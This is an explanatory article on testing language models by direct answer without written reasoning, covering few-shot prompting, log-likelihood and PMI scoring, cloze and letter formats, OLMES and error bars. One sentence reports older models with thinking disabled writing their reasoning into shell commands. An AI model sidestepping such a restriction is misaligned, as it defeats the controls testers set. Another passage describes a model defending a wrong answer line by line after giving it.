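# Testing pretrained language models by direct answer, without written reasoning: validity and uses

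## What a direct-answer test of a pretrained model is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. The easiest way to find out what such a model can do is to give it a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. In a direct-answer test, the model must answer immediately, without writing out any working, using a calculator or search engine, or trying again. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* (a lecture from a course on training language models), calls one form of this test the standard for models that have completed only the first stage of training. More recently, researchers have also used direct-answer tests on finished models to see how much they can work out without writing anything down.

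A direct-answer test is easy to run but harder to interpret. A model that fails a question in this format may get it right if it can write out its reasoning first, and a model that scores well may still do poorly on long tasks that involve using tools.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. According to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *How models are made*, the model turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers, puts the lists through 96 layers of matrix multiplication, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. One run through these steps is called a forward pass. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again,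 so a forty-token answer takes forty forward passes.

The amount of arithmetic in a pass depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, and hardly at all on the difficulty of the question. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation lists 36 layers for the larger of two models that anyone can download. That model uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets) on each token, whether the text is simple or difficult.

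Training begins with the same task. The network guesses the next token of some real text, an algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and every weight changes slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of information and many patterns of language but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's *babbage-002*, the product page for one small base model, warns customers of this.

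Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers written by people, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or from a program that checks the result, such as by running tests on code. Post-training can matter more to users than the model's size. UT Austin cites a 2022 OpenAI experiment in which human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The comparison covered helpfulness on one set of prompts, so it does not show that the smaller model is more capable. Still, the result makes it risky to apply findings about base models to post-trained ones, or the reverse.

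### One question, put three ways

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) illustrate what written working can do with a question about a cafeteria. It has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. The prompt put a solved problem about tennis balls before this question. When the tennis solution gave only the answer, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which is wrong. When the solution showed each step, the model did too, subtracting 20 from 23 to get 3, then adding 6 to get 9.

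The intermediate text is called a chain of thought. It helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the 3 was already in the input when the model had to add 6. In the direct version, the model had to get from the question to the number without writing any intermediate steps, and there are limits to what it can compute that way.

A model that answers first and explains afterwards has taken a direct-answer test, however long its reply, because written reasoning can only affect an answer that comes after it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended this line by line, which could not have influenced the answer it had already given. A reasoning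 model considered pencils, coffee beans and candles before choosing coffee.

The same kind of question can also be turned into a task for an agent. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, define agents as "simply models using tools in loops". The harness is the software that runs the loop. It calls the model, carries out any tool use the model requests, and feeds back the result. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Agent*, took problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and split each into its question and its premises. They rewrote every premise as a separate document and put all 32,315 documents into one database. If the cafeteria problem were converted this way, the model would receive little more than "how many apples does the cafeteria have?" and would have to use a search tool to find the 23, the 20 and the 6 in the database.

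GPT-5 solved about 67% of these tasks, roughly 33 percentage points less than when its prompt contained all the necessary documents. DeepSeek-V3 solved 19%. Difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to explain the failures, because Zhu and colleagues kept only problems that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could solve when given the documents. Tool use is a more likely explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 made on average less than one search per task, while GPT-5 made about ten. The agentic version of a primary-school sum therefore largely tests whether the model keeps searching, which the direct-answer version does not measure.

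Agentic scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Lambert gives an extreme example from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark (a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks), where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one environment with no harness and 97.1% with one built for it by hand. Direct-answer tests use much less software around the model, but they still use some.

### "Single-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot"

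Here "single-shot" means one attempt at an immediate answer. Elsewhere it can mean just one attempt, in contrast to measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It can also mean one turn of conversation, a question and a reply with no follow-up, though the model might reason for pages in that reply. The similar term "one-shot" usually means that the prompt contains one worked example. The number of worked examples is a separate choice, so a single-shot test can also be "5-shot", the usual format for giving base models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

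The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt held only an instruction. The one-shot condition added one solved example, and the few-shot condition added as many as would fit in the context window, typically between 10 and 100. The model's weights stayed the same in all three conditions, and the examples were simply part of the text it had to continue.

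A base model needs solved examples because it has been trained only to continue text, and a natural continuation of a bare exam question is another exam question. Brown and colleagues describe a subtler version of this problem with LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage shows that only one word is missing, so a base model spreads its probability over longer continuations too, which lowers its score. Brown and colleagues therefore recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved ones in front. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with many. With a single example it fell to 72.5%, perhaps, they suggest, because one example was too few for the model to recognize the pattern.

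The effect can be much larger. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no examples, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many, all from the same stored knowledge. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the expected style of answer, were unlike the training data. They leave open whether a model learns anything new from worked examples or only recognises a task it has seen before. Either way, the score of 14.4% was well below the share of the questions GPT-3 could answer.

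Worked examples also determine whether a base model writes out its reasoning. In the cafeteria case, the model went straight to the answer because the example about tennis balls did, though nobody had forbidden it to write out its working. Post-trained models seldom need examples to steer them in this way. Lambert reports that by early 2025 testers had switched to giving them the question alone.

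### Base models, and finished models with reasoning switched off

Many current models produce a chain of thought by default because their post-training rewarded it. A tester who wants an immediate answer from one of them has to prevent this reasoning, which makes the test a reasoning-off test. Its format is much like that of a base-model test, with a question followed by a short answer, but the model has had a great deal of further training since pretraining. Some of that training may have been on very similar questions, and most of the model's practice on hard problems may have been with written reasoning allowed. These differences could raise or lower the score, and there is no general correction for them.

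Methods for switching off reasoning in a downloadable model can be crude. The programmer Ronacher says the program DwarfStar starts the model's reply with the marker that normally closes a block of reasoning, so the model continues as if its reasoning were over. This does not always work, and Ronacher has seen older models with thinking disabled write their reasoning into shell commands instead.

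Outsiders can usually run only the reasoning-off kind of test on the leading closed models, which companies run on their own machines. These companies sell access to the post-trained model and keep the base model private. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, attribute restricted releases in general to commercial interests and growing worry about misuse. There have been exceptions. A contributor to the forum thread *Impressions from base GPT-4* described access to that base model as "given very selectively for research purposes". OpenAI also sold access to two small base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to anyone who wanted it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set their shutdown for 28 September 2026, and by November OpenAI no longer listed either model as awaiting shutdown. Independent work on base models therefore relies mostly on those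 whose weights are public.

Even the reasoning-off test is getting harder to run. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as accepting an instruction not to reason, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the Claude Fable 5 series as not accepting one. GPT-6 Astra also does not return the probabilities behind its answers, which rules out some scoring methods.

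A model whose reasoning can't be turned off may still answer without reasoning sometimes, so testers may still be able to collect direct answers from it. *nocot-bench* (Nanda, 2026), a set of reasoning-off tests, publishes answers from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Nanda checks replies for signs of reasoning and marks any reasoned answer wrong, even if it is correct. The check relies on what the company's interface reports, and Nanda warns that a missing count of reasoning tokens does not show whether the model reasoned.

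### How testing changed between 2020 and 2026

Brown and colleagues established testing by prompt alone in 2020, when they ran GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets. Earlier practice was to retrain a model for each task. Chain-of-thought prompting spread from 2022, after Wei and colleagues showed that it could more than double the largest models' scores on GSM8K. Testers soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question had much the same effect. Reasoning models, which are trained to reason step by step without being prompted to, arrived in 2024 with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 followed from China, and Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that their papers appeared on the same day in January 2025. Meanwhile, attention was moving to agents. SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in software projects, dates from October 2023,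 when Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of its tasks. Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5% in June 2026, but on a smaller, vetted set of tasks and with different software around the model, so the two figures show a trend but are not directly comparable.

### Validity and reliability

Two ideas from the study of human testing, constructs and construct validity, apply to all the evidence on these scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses "construct", a term from social science, for a quantity that can't be measured directly, such as mathematical ability, unlike height. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure. For example, a written driving-theory test may have high construct validity as a test of knowing the rules, but it has low construct validity as a test of driving, because someone can get full marks and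 be unable to park. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

What a direct-answer test shows depends on how one describes the ability being tested. The answer 27 is reasonable evidence, as far as one question goes, that the model could not do that sum without writing out its reasoning. It is no evidence that the model could not do the sum at all, since the same model got the correct answer, 9, when it could write out its reasoning.

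Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when only irrelevant things change. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos and then 73 a minute later is unreliable. A scale that shows 73 every time for a person who weighs 70 is reliable but wrong, so a consistent score isn't necessarily valid. For language models, the irrelevant things include the order of the answer options, the wording of the prompt and, when the software picks tokens at random, chance. Lambert reports how much scores varied by chance when a team ran 14 models three times each on the same tests with unchanged prompts. The standard deviation was 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

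## How direct answers are scored

Human examiners readily accept "hemoglobin", "haemoglobin" and "it's hemoglobin" as the same answer, but a program that compares text character by character treats them as three different answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) calls this the Key Problem, because the best automatic judges of whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Direct-answer tests avoid the problem by restricting what can count as an answer. Either the tester supplies a few options and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each, or the model writes a few words and a program compares them with a reference answer.

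Testers mostly use probabilities for base models, since this works even when a model can't yet write a usable answer. For post-trained models accessed through a company's interface, they often have to use written answers because many companies don't return probabilities.

### Log-likelihood scoring, step by step

To score an option, the software adds it to the end of the question and runs the model on the whole text. At each position in the option, it looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these probabilities together would give the probability of the whole option, but the product soon becomes tiny, so the software adds their natural logarithms instead. For an option *a* made of tokens a₁ to aₘ, following a prompt *x*:

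log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

This sum is the option's log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the option. A log-likelihood of −4.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1.1%, and −6.0 to about 0.25%. The software repeats the calculation for every option and takes the one with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer.

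Scoring a given answer takes one forward pass, however many tokens the answer has, because the text is already complete and the network can calculate its predictions for all positions at once.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the last step, comparing the scores. The question is "Which protein carries oxygen in the blood?" and the options are water, hemoglobin and red blood cells. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "hemoglobin" into three tokens with log probabilities of −5.2, −0.6 and −0.2, which add up to −6.0. Water scores −4.5 and red blood cells −7.5, so water has the highest score even though it is not a protein.

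Water has two unfair advantages here. It is short, and every further token in an option adds another negative number to the sum. It is also a common word, likely to turn up after almost any question. Testers have a correction for each:

- Raw score: log P(a | x)
- Per-character score: log P(a | x) ÷ number of characters in *a*
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI): log P(a | x) − log P(a)

The term log P(a) is the log prior, the log-likelihood of the same answer when the question is missing and the prompt is only a stub such as "Answer:". PMI therefore measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. With invented priors, the full calculation looks like this:

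| Option (invented figures) | Raw score | Characters | Per-character score | Log prior | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | **−4.5** | 5 | −0.90 | −7 | 2.5 |
| hemoglobin | −6.0 | 10 | −0.60 | −14 | **8.0** |
| red blood cells | −7.5 | 15 | **−0.50** | −12 | 4.5 |

The same model has now produced three different answers to the same question, depending on the scoring rule. Per-character scoring selects red blood cells, which carry oxygen but are not a protein, because it divides the answer's log-probability by its 15 characters. PMI selects hemoglobin because that word is about 3,000 times more probable after the question than after the stub alone, compared with 90 times for red blood cells and 12 times for water.

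Brown and colleagues often divided by the number of tokens instead of characters, which makes the result depend on how a model's vocabulary splits words. If "hemoglobin" and "red blood cells" are three tokens each, "hemoglobin" scores higher, at −2.0 against −2.5. If the vocabulary split "hemoglobin" into two tokens with the same total, its score would be −3.0 and "red blood cells" would score higher. Dividing by characters, or by bytes as Biderman and colleagues do, removes this dependence.

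### Surface form competition

The three options in the invented example have a combined probability of only 1.4%. The other 98.6% belongs to unlisted text, some of which is correct. If the British spelling "haemoglobin" had a probability of 1%, the two spellings together would be more probable than "water", but raw scoring counts only the spelling on the list.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. Its main example asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. The model gives some probability to "bathtub", a natural answer that isn't among the options, and this leaves less for "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when the correct option read "U.S.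 of A."

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a version of PMI with a prior suited to the task. A prior calculated with no context varied wildly, so they calculated it from just the end of the prompt, such as "because" or "? the answer is:". Brown and colleagues had already used a similar correction on a few datasets. Holtzman and colleagues compared their method with other scoring rules on every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, using base models and prompts without worked examples. Depending on the model, PMI gave the best or joint-best score on between 62.5% and 87% of the datasets. For the largest GPT-3 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy was 33.2% with raw scoring, 43.8% with per-token scoring and 58.0% with PMI.

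PMI did badly on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the best continuation of a passage. The same GPT-3 scored 77.2% with per-token scoring and 53.5% with PMI. HellaSwag's wrong endings came from an older language model, and many are on topic but oddly written. An ending's plausibility as English therefore helps identify the right answer, and PMI subtracts much of that signal.

It is less clear that competition between wordings explains PMI's success. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing the questions in COPA, a dataset of causes and effects. An original question compares "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as endings to "the bar closed because". The reversed version puts each reason first and scores the same ending, "the bar closed", both times, so different wordings can't compete. They concluded that competition was the primary cause of raw scoring's lower results. But removing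 it improved raw scoring in only four of the eight models, by at most 4 points. Accuracy fell in three models, including the largest, where it dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%. PMI had reached 89.2% with that model on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original wording was more natural. That may be right, but it means the experiment does not separate the two explanations very well.

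*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) formally measures the effect as the total probability of all unlisted synonyms of the options. It also shows that competition can't change the answer when the total probability of all unlisted text is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The invented example is far from meeting this condition, since 98.6% of the probability is on unlisted text and the gap is less than one percentage point. However, as the title states, moving more probability onto the listed options does not always make a model more accurate.

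### Accuracy and two continuous measures

Once every option has a score, the software still has to turn the scores into a mark. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, set out three ways to do this, building on earlier work. If *s* is an option's score and *c* is the correct option, the mark for one question is:

- Accuracy: 1 if s(c) is the highest score, otherwise 0
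- Conditional answer probability: exp(s(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(s) over all options
- Answer probability: exp(s(c))

The test result is the average over all questions. In the invented example, the raw scores give hemoglobin an accuracy of 0, a conditional answer probability of 17.5% and an answer probability of 0.25%.

Now suppose more training raises hemoglobin's log-likelihood from −6.0 to −5.0. Accuracy is still 0, because water still has a higher log-likelihood, but the conditional answer probability more than doubles to 37%, and the answer probability rises to 0.67%. The continuous measures can therefore show progress when accuracy does not change. Only conditional answer probability can rise merely because the wrong options have become less likely, since answer probability depends only on the correct option.

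Neither measure is a true probability once the software has normalised the scores. With PMI, hemoglobin's "answer probability" is exp(8), or about 2,981. Such numbers can still help compare training runs. Repeated measurement would show how steady each measure is from one run to the next.

### Cloze, multiple-choice and hybrid formulations

So far the prompt has contained only the question. This is the cloze formulation, and there are two common alternatives.

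| Formulation | Prompt in the invented example | Text that the model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question alone | "water", "hemoglobin", "red blood cells" |
| Multiple-choice | The question, then the options labelled A, B and C | "A", "B", "C" |
| Hybrid | The question, then the options without labels | "water", "hemoglobin", "red blood cells" |

This is Qian and colleagues' version of the hybrid. Biderman and colleagues use "hybrid" for a prompt that keeps the letters but scores the full answers, so two results labeled "hybrid" may come from different prompts.

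Brown and colleagues used the cloze formulation for most of GPT-3's multiple-choice tests, and it became the norm for a while. It suits a base model, which only has to continue a text. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued that it led researchers to underestimate their models. One reason they gave is that cloze scoring mixes how likely a sentence is to be the answer with how likely anyone is to write it. If a question asks which quotation comes from *Macbeth*, the Shakespearean line may score lower because it is unusual English. The model also can't compare the options, since each is scored separately. This makes an option such as "none of the above" meaningless, because the prompt doesn't contain the options it refers to.

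Listing the options in the prompt and scoring their letters removes most of these difficulties. Each letter is normally a single token, so the scores need no correction for length. Letter scoring also takes only one forward pass for a question with four options, whereas cloze scoring ordinarily takes four, or eight with PMI.

When answer options are labelled with letters, the label in the prompt and the letter in the answer can be different tokens, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, puts a space before each letter in the list so that the two tokens match.

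### Why choosing a letter is a skill of its own

To answer with a letter, a model has to find the right option and then output its label. Robinson and colleagues use the term "symbol binding" for the ability to connect the two. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) tests this ability separately, using questions that need almost no knowledge. One prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. Because the prompt states the answer, a model that gets this wrong is more likely to have trouble with the format than to lack the knowledge.

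GPT-3 often had this problem. Robinson and colleagues gave it a question with pizza, a lollipop and French beans as options A, B and C. "A" was the most probable letter, and it still was after they swapped pizza and French beans. A tester who had seen only one order could have mistaken the choice of letter for an opinion about the foods.

To measure the problem, they asked each question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options), then calculated the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. A model that picks the same option wherever it appears in the list scores 100%. With four options, a model that always picks "A" scores 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that is consistently wrong can still score 100%.

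On a sample of 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 was close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, but only about half as well as two models OpenAI had made by training it further: Codex, on computer code, and InstructGPT, on following instructions. Accuracy followed the same pattern. With five worked examples, GPT-3 got 57.4% on OpenBookQA with its best cloze score and only 41.4% with letters. Codex did far better with letters, at 83.0% against 65.6%. The gap between the two models was therefore about 8 points with cloze scoring and 42 with letters.

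Later base models have acquired symbol binding during pretraining, although these results made it look like a product of post-training. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on the broad exam MMLU in both formulations during its training. Its letter scores stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its cloze scores were above chance well before that, so it had learned some of the answers before it learned to give them as letters. The letter scores later overtook the cloze scores.

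The same reversal appears across models. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. The weakest eight scored near chance with letters but above chance with cloze, while the strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze. Neither formulation is therefore a fair test for all base models, because letter scores underestimate what weak models have learned and cloze scores underestimate how much better the strong ones are.

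In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied two small post-trained models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to recover a piece of information from a network's internal numbers. At the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer", a probe could already recover which option the model would choose. It could recover that option's letter only at the end of the prompt, and only in the network's later layers.

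Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in place. Probes at the line break still found the winning text but not its letter, while probes near the point where the model answers found the letter but not the text. This fits the model selecting an option first and then looking up its label, so it could select the right option but give the wrong letter. However, the evidence comes from easy questions and post-trained models, and base models may work differently.

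A tester can mistake a problem with the answer format for a lack of knowledge. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. It scored 72.4% with cloze and 26.5% with letters, the latter about the level of guessing. They point out that if letters had been the standard format in 2020, researchers might have decided that the model's training data was worthless and spent months trying to fix it.

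### Short generated answers and exact match

When a tester can't see the model's probabilities, or when a question has no sensible list of options, the model must write its answer. With greedy decoding, the software takes the most probable token at each step, which gives one fixed answer per question. With sampling, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the tester averages the scores over several attempts.

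To find the answer in a model's reply, a program typically uses a search pattern, such as "whatever comes after 'Answer:'". It then cleans up the extracted text and checks whether it is identical to the reference answer, a method called exact match. A pattern that suits one model's usual format may miss correct answers from another. In that case, the score reflects both whether the model answered correctly and whether it followed the expected format.

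If the software has access to the model's token probabilities, it can check for an exact match without generating anything. It runs the model once on the question followed by the reference answer and checks whether each token of the answer was the most probable one at its position. If any token was not, greedy decoding would have produced different output.

Exact match and log-likelihood scoring can disagree about the same model. In the invented example, raw scoring selects "water", but water has a probability of only 1.1%, so the model might write something quite different. If its most probable reply were "haemoglobin", exact match against "hemoglobin" would also mark the model wrong, unless the tester had listed both spellings. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which the two methods disagreed even on multiple-choice benchmarks.

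### Rescaling so that guessing scores zero

Random guessing gets about 25% on questions with four options and 50% on yes-or-no questions, so percentages from different tests are hard to compare or average. A common correction is:

rescaled score = (y − b) ÷ (1 − b), or 0 if the result is negative

Here *y* is the accuracy and *b* is the accuracy expected from guessing, both on a scale from 0 to 1. After rescaling, guessing scores 0 and a perfect result still scores 1. Rescaling can reverse a comparison between two benchmarks. In Gu and colleagues' results, Llama2-7B scores 84.0% on ARC-Easy, which nearly always has four options, and 86.1% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. The rescaled scores are 0.79 and 0.72, so the model did better on ARC-Easy relative to guessing.

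A score above zero doesn't prove that a model has used the question. Holtzman and colleagues scored "yes" and "no" on BoolQ with the questions removed, and two of the GPT-3 models still got 62.2%, or 0.24 after rescaling, because one answer is more common in the dataset. Setting negative results to zero also hides worse-than-chance results, which might be a sign of a fault in the test.

### The evaluation harness and the OLMES standard

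A tester has to choose a formulation, a correction, a measure and a set of worked examples, and published results often leave out some of these choices. Meta reported a score of 78.6% for its Llama-3 8B model on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", while a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face gave the same model 60.2% on a test with the same name. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the formulation, because Meta used answer letters and the leaderboard used cloze.

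The most direct remedy is shared software. EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues describe. It can record the log-likelihood of a given answer, the average log-likelihood of running text, or the text that a model generates. A short configuration file specifies each test, and changing two lines switches ARC from cloze to letters. Each test has a default configuration, usually matching what most model developers do, but users can change it. A result is therefore reproducible only if the tester also publishes the configuration and the software version.

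OLMES, which comes mainly from the Allen Institute for AI, fixes the exact prompt and five hand-picked worked examples for each of ten multiple-choice tests. It also fixes the cloze scoring rule for each test. Three tests whose answers tend to be unusual phrases, including OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, use PMI, five use per-character scores, and two use raw scores. Gu and colleagues chose these rules largely by checking which gave the 15 models their highest scores, and found that the prescribed rule gave scores on average within about one point of the best rule for each model.

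OLMES deals with symbol binding by running both the letter and cloze formulations and keeping the better result. Llama3-8B's reported score therefore comes from letters on ARC-Challenge and from cloze on HellaSwag. This is a sensible way to compare a weak base model with a strong one, but when both results are close to chance, keeping the higher one will tend to make the model look slightly better than it is. Qian and colleagues object that OLMES picks its settings by convention and by the accuracy they produce, without testing how informative the resulting scores are.

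The two projects disagree on how to average scores across MMLU's 57 subjects, which have different numbers of questions. OLMES gives each subject equal weight. Biderman and colleagues consider it correct to give each question equal weight, as MMLU's official code does, and report that the choice can shift results by several percentage points. Gu and colleagues found that it generally made little difference.

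## How stable the scores are: evidence from repeated measurement

OLMES and the evaluation harness let a tester repeat a test exactly, but an exact repeat doesn't show how much the score depends on choices the tester could reasonably have made differently. Four things can change a score while the model's ability stays much the same. A different sample of questions might have suited the model better, and so might a different wording or scoring setup. A base model's scores also rise and fall between checkpoints, the copies of its weights that developers save during training. A model that picks its tokens at random can also answer the same question differently each time. A remedy for one often does nothing for the others, so asking a thousand more questions won't correct for a badly chosen prompt.

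### The sample of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar questions. The tester wants to know the model's average over the whole collection, and the score on the drawn questions is an estimate of it. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

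standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score will contain the true average about 95% of the time.

If a model gets 70% on a test of 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 6 points either side, from 64% to 76%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the range to about 3 points either side. Halving the range takes four times as many questions. HumanEval, a widely used programming test, has only 164 questions, so the 95% range for a score of 70% is 63% to 77%.

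The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and in many tests they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong together. Miller's correction treats the questions on each passage as a cluster and accounts for the correlation between their results. On one set of results from Anthropic's models, this tripled the standard error for DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The correction made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test, which has only three or four questions per passage.

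A score is mostly useful for comparing models, and the comparison can be more precise than either score. If two models answer the same questions, the tester can subtract one model's mark from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of the average difference. This largely cancels out the effect of questions that are hard for both models. By Miller's formula, if the two models' marks are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance (the square of the standard error) is half what it would be if the two scores were treated as independent.

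Miller illustrates the comparison with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, even though it is the smallest of the three. The 95% confidence intervals for the other two differences include zero, so those leads could easily be chance.

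A tester can also work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. However, the calculation mistakenly reduces the variance by a third, when a correlation of 0.5 should halve it. Correcting this gives about 730 questions. The calculation also assumes that the marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that repeated attempts add no randomness.

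### Repeated attempts at the same question

When the software picks tokens at random, part of the error comes from the attempts themselves. Miller separates the two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between attempts) ÷ n

If a model's chance of success is spread evenly across the questions from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between attempts at the same question averages 1/6, so attempts account for two-thirds of the total. Asking every question twice and averaging the scores cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variance between questions remains.

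A direct-answer test can reach that limit in a single run. If the model would choose the correct letter 80% of the time, the software can read this probability and award 0.8 marks instead of drawing a letter at random. This doesn't work with written reasoning, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. By Miller's formula, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 730 questions when the probabilities are read directly, and about 3,600 when each model gives one randomly drawn answer per question.

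Testers who can't see the probabilities could use greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce the error. On a true-or-false question, greedy decoding is always right if the model would get it right 60% of the time, and always wrong if the model would get it right 40% of the time. The attempts no longer vary, but in the evenly spread example the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single random attempt, so the error is no smaller. Greedy decoding can also shift the average. In another of Miller's examples, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

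Repeating a test on the same questions reveals only part of its error. Lambert reports a standard deviation of 0.22 points for MMLU, which measures how much a score varies between runs. It doesn't include error from the choice of questions, because every run used the same ones.

In *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues find that rankings based on pass@k are often unstable when the tester can run only a few attempts. They propose estimating each model's underlying chance of success and reporting a range around it.

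### Rewording the question

The calculations so far treat the wording of each question as fixed. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question and kept the answer options and their order the same. They then gave all six versions to 34 models, nearly all of them post-trained, with an instruction to reply with only the number of the correct option. The software took the most probable token as the answer, so the results didn't depend on random sampling.

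On average, the models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test. Scores also mostly fell when the questions were paraphrased. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better with the original wording, five did about the same and one did worse.

The order of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 for fully reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. On every test, tau between the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions was above 0.9. However, the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording the questions is unlikely to reverse the order of models that far apart. The result is weaker evidence that the order of two models would hold if their scores differed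 by only a point.

The reason the scores fell is less clear. Models may have seen the original questions during training. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this for the older tests, but with only six tests the trend was not statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also have been slightly worse questions than the originals. Lunardi and colleagues checked the paraphrases' meaning only indirectly and list manual checks as future work.

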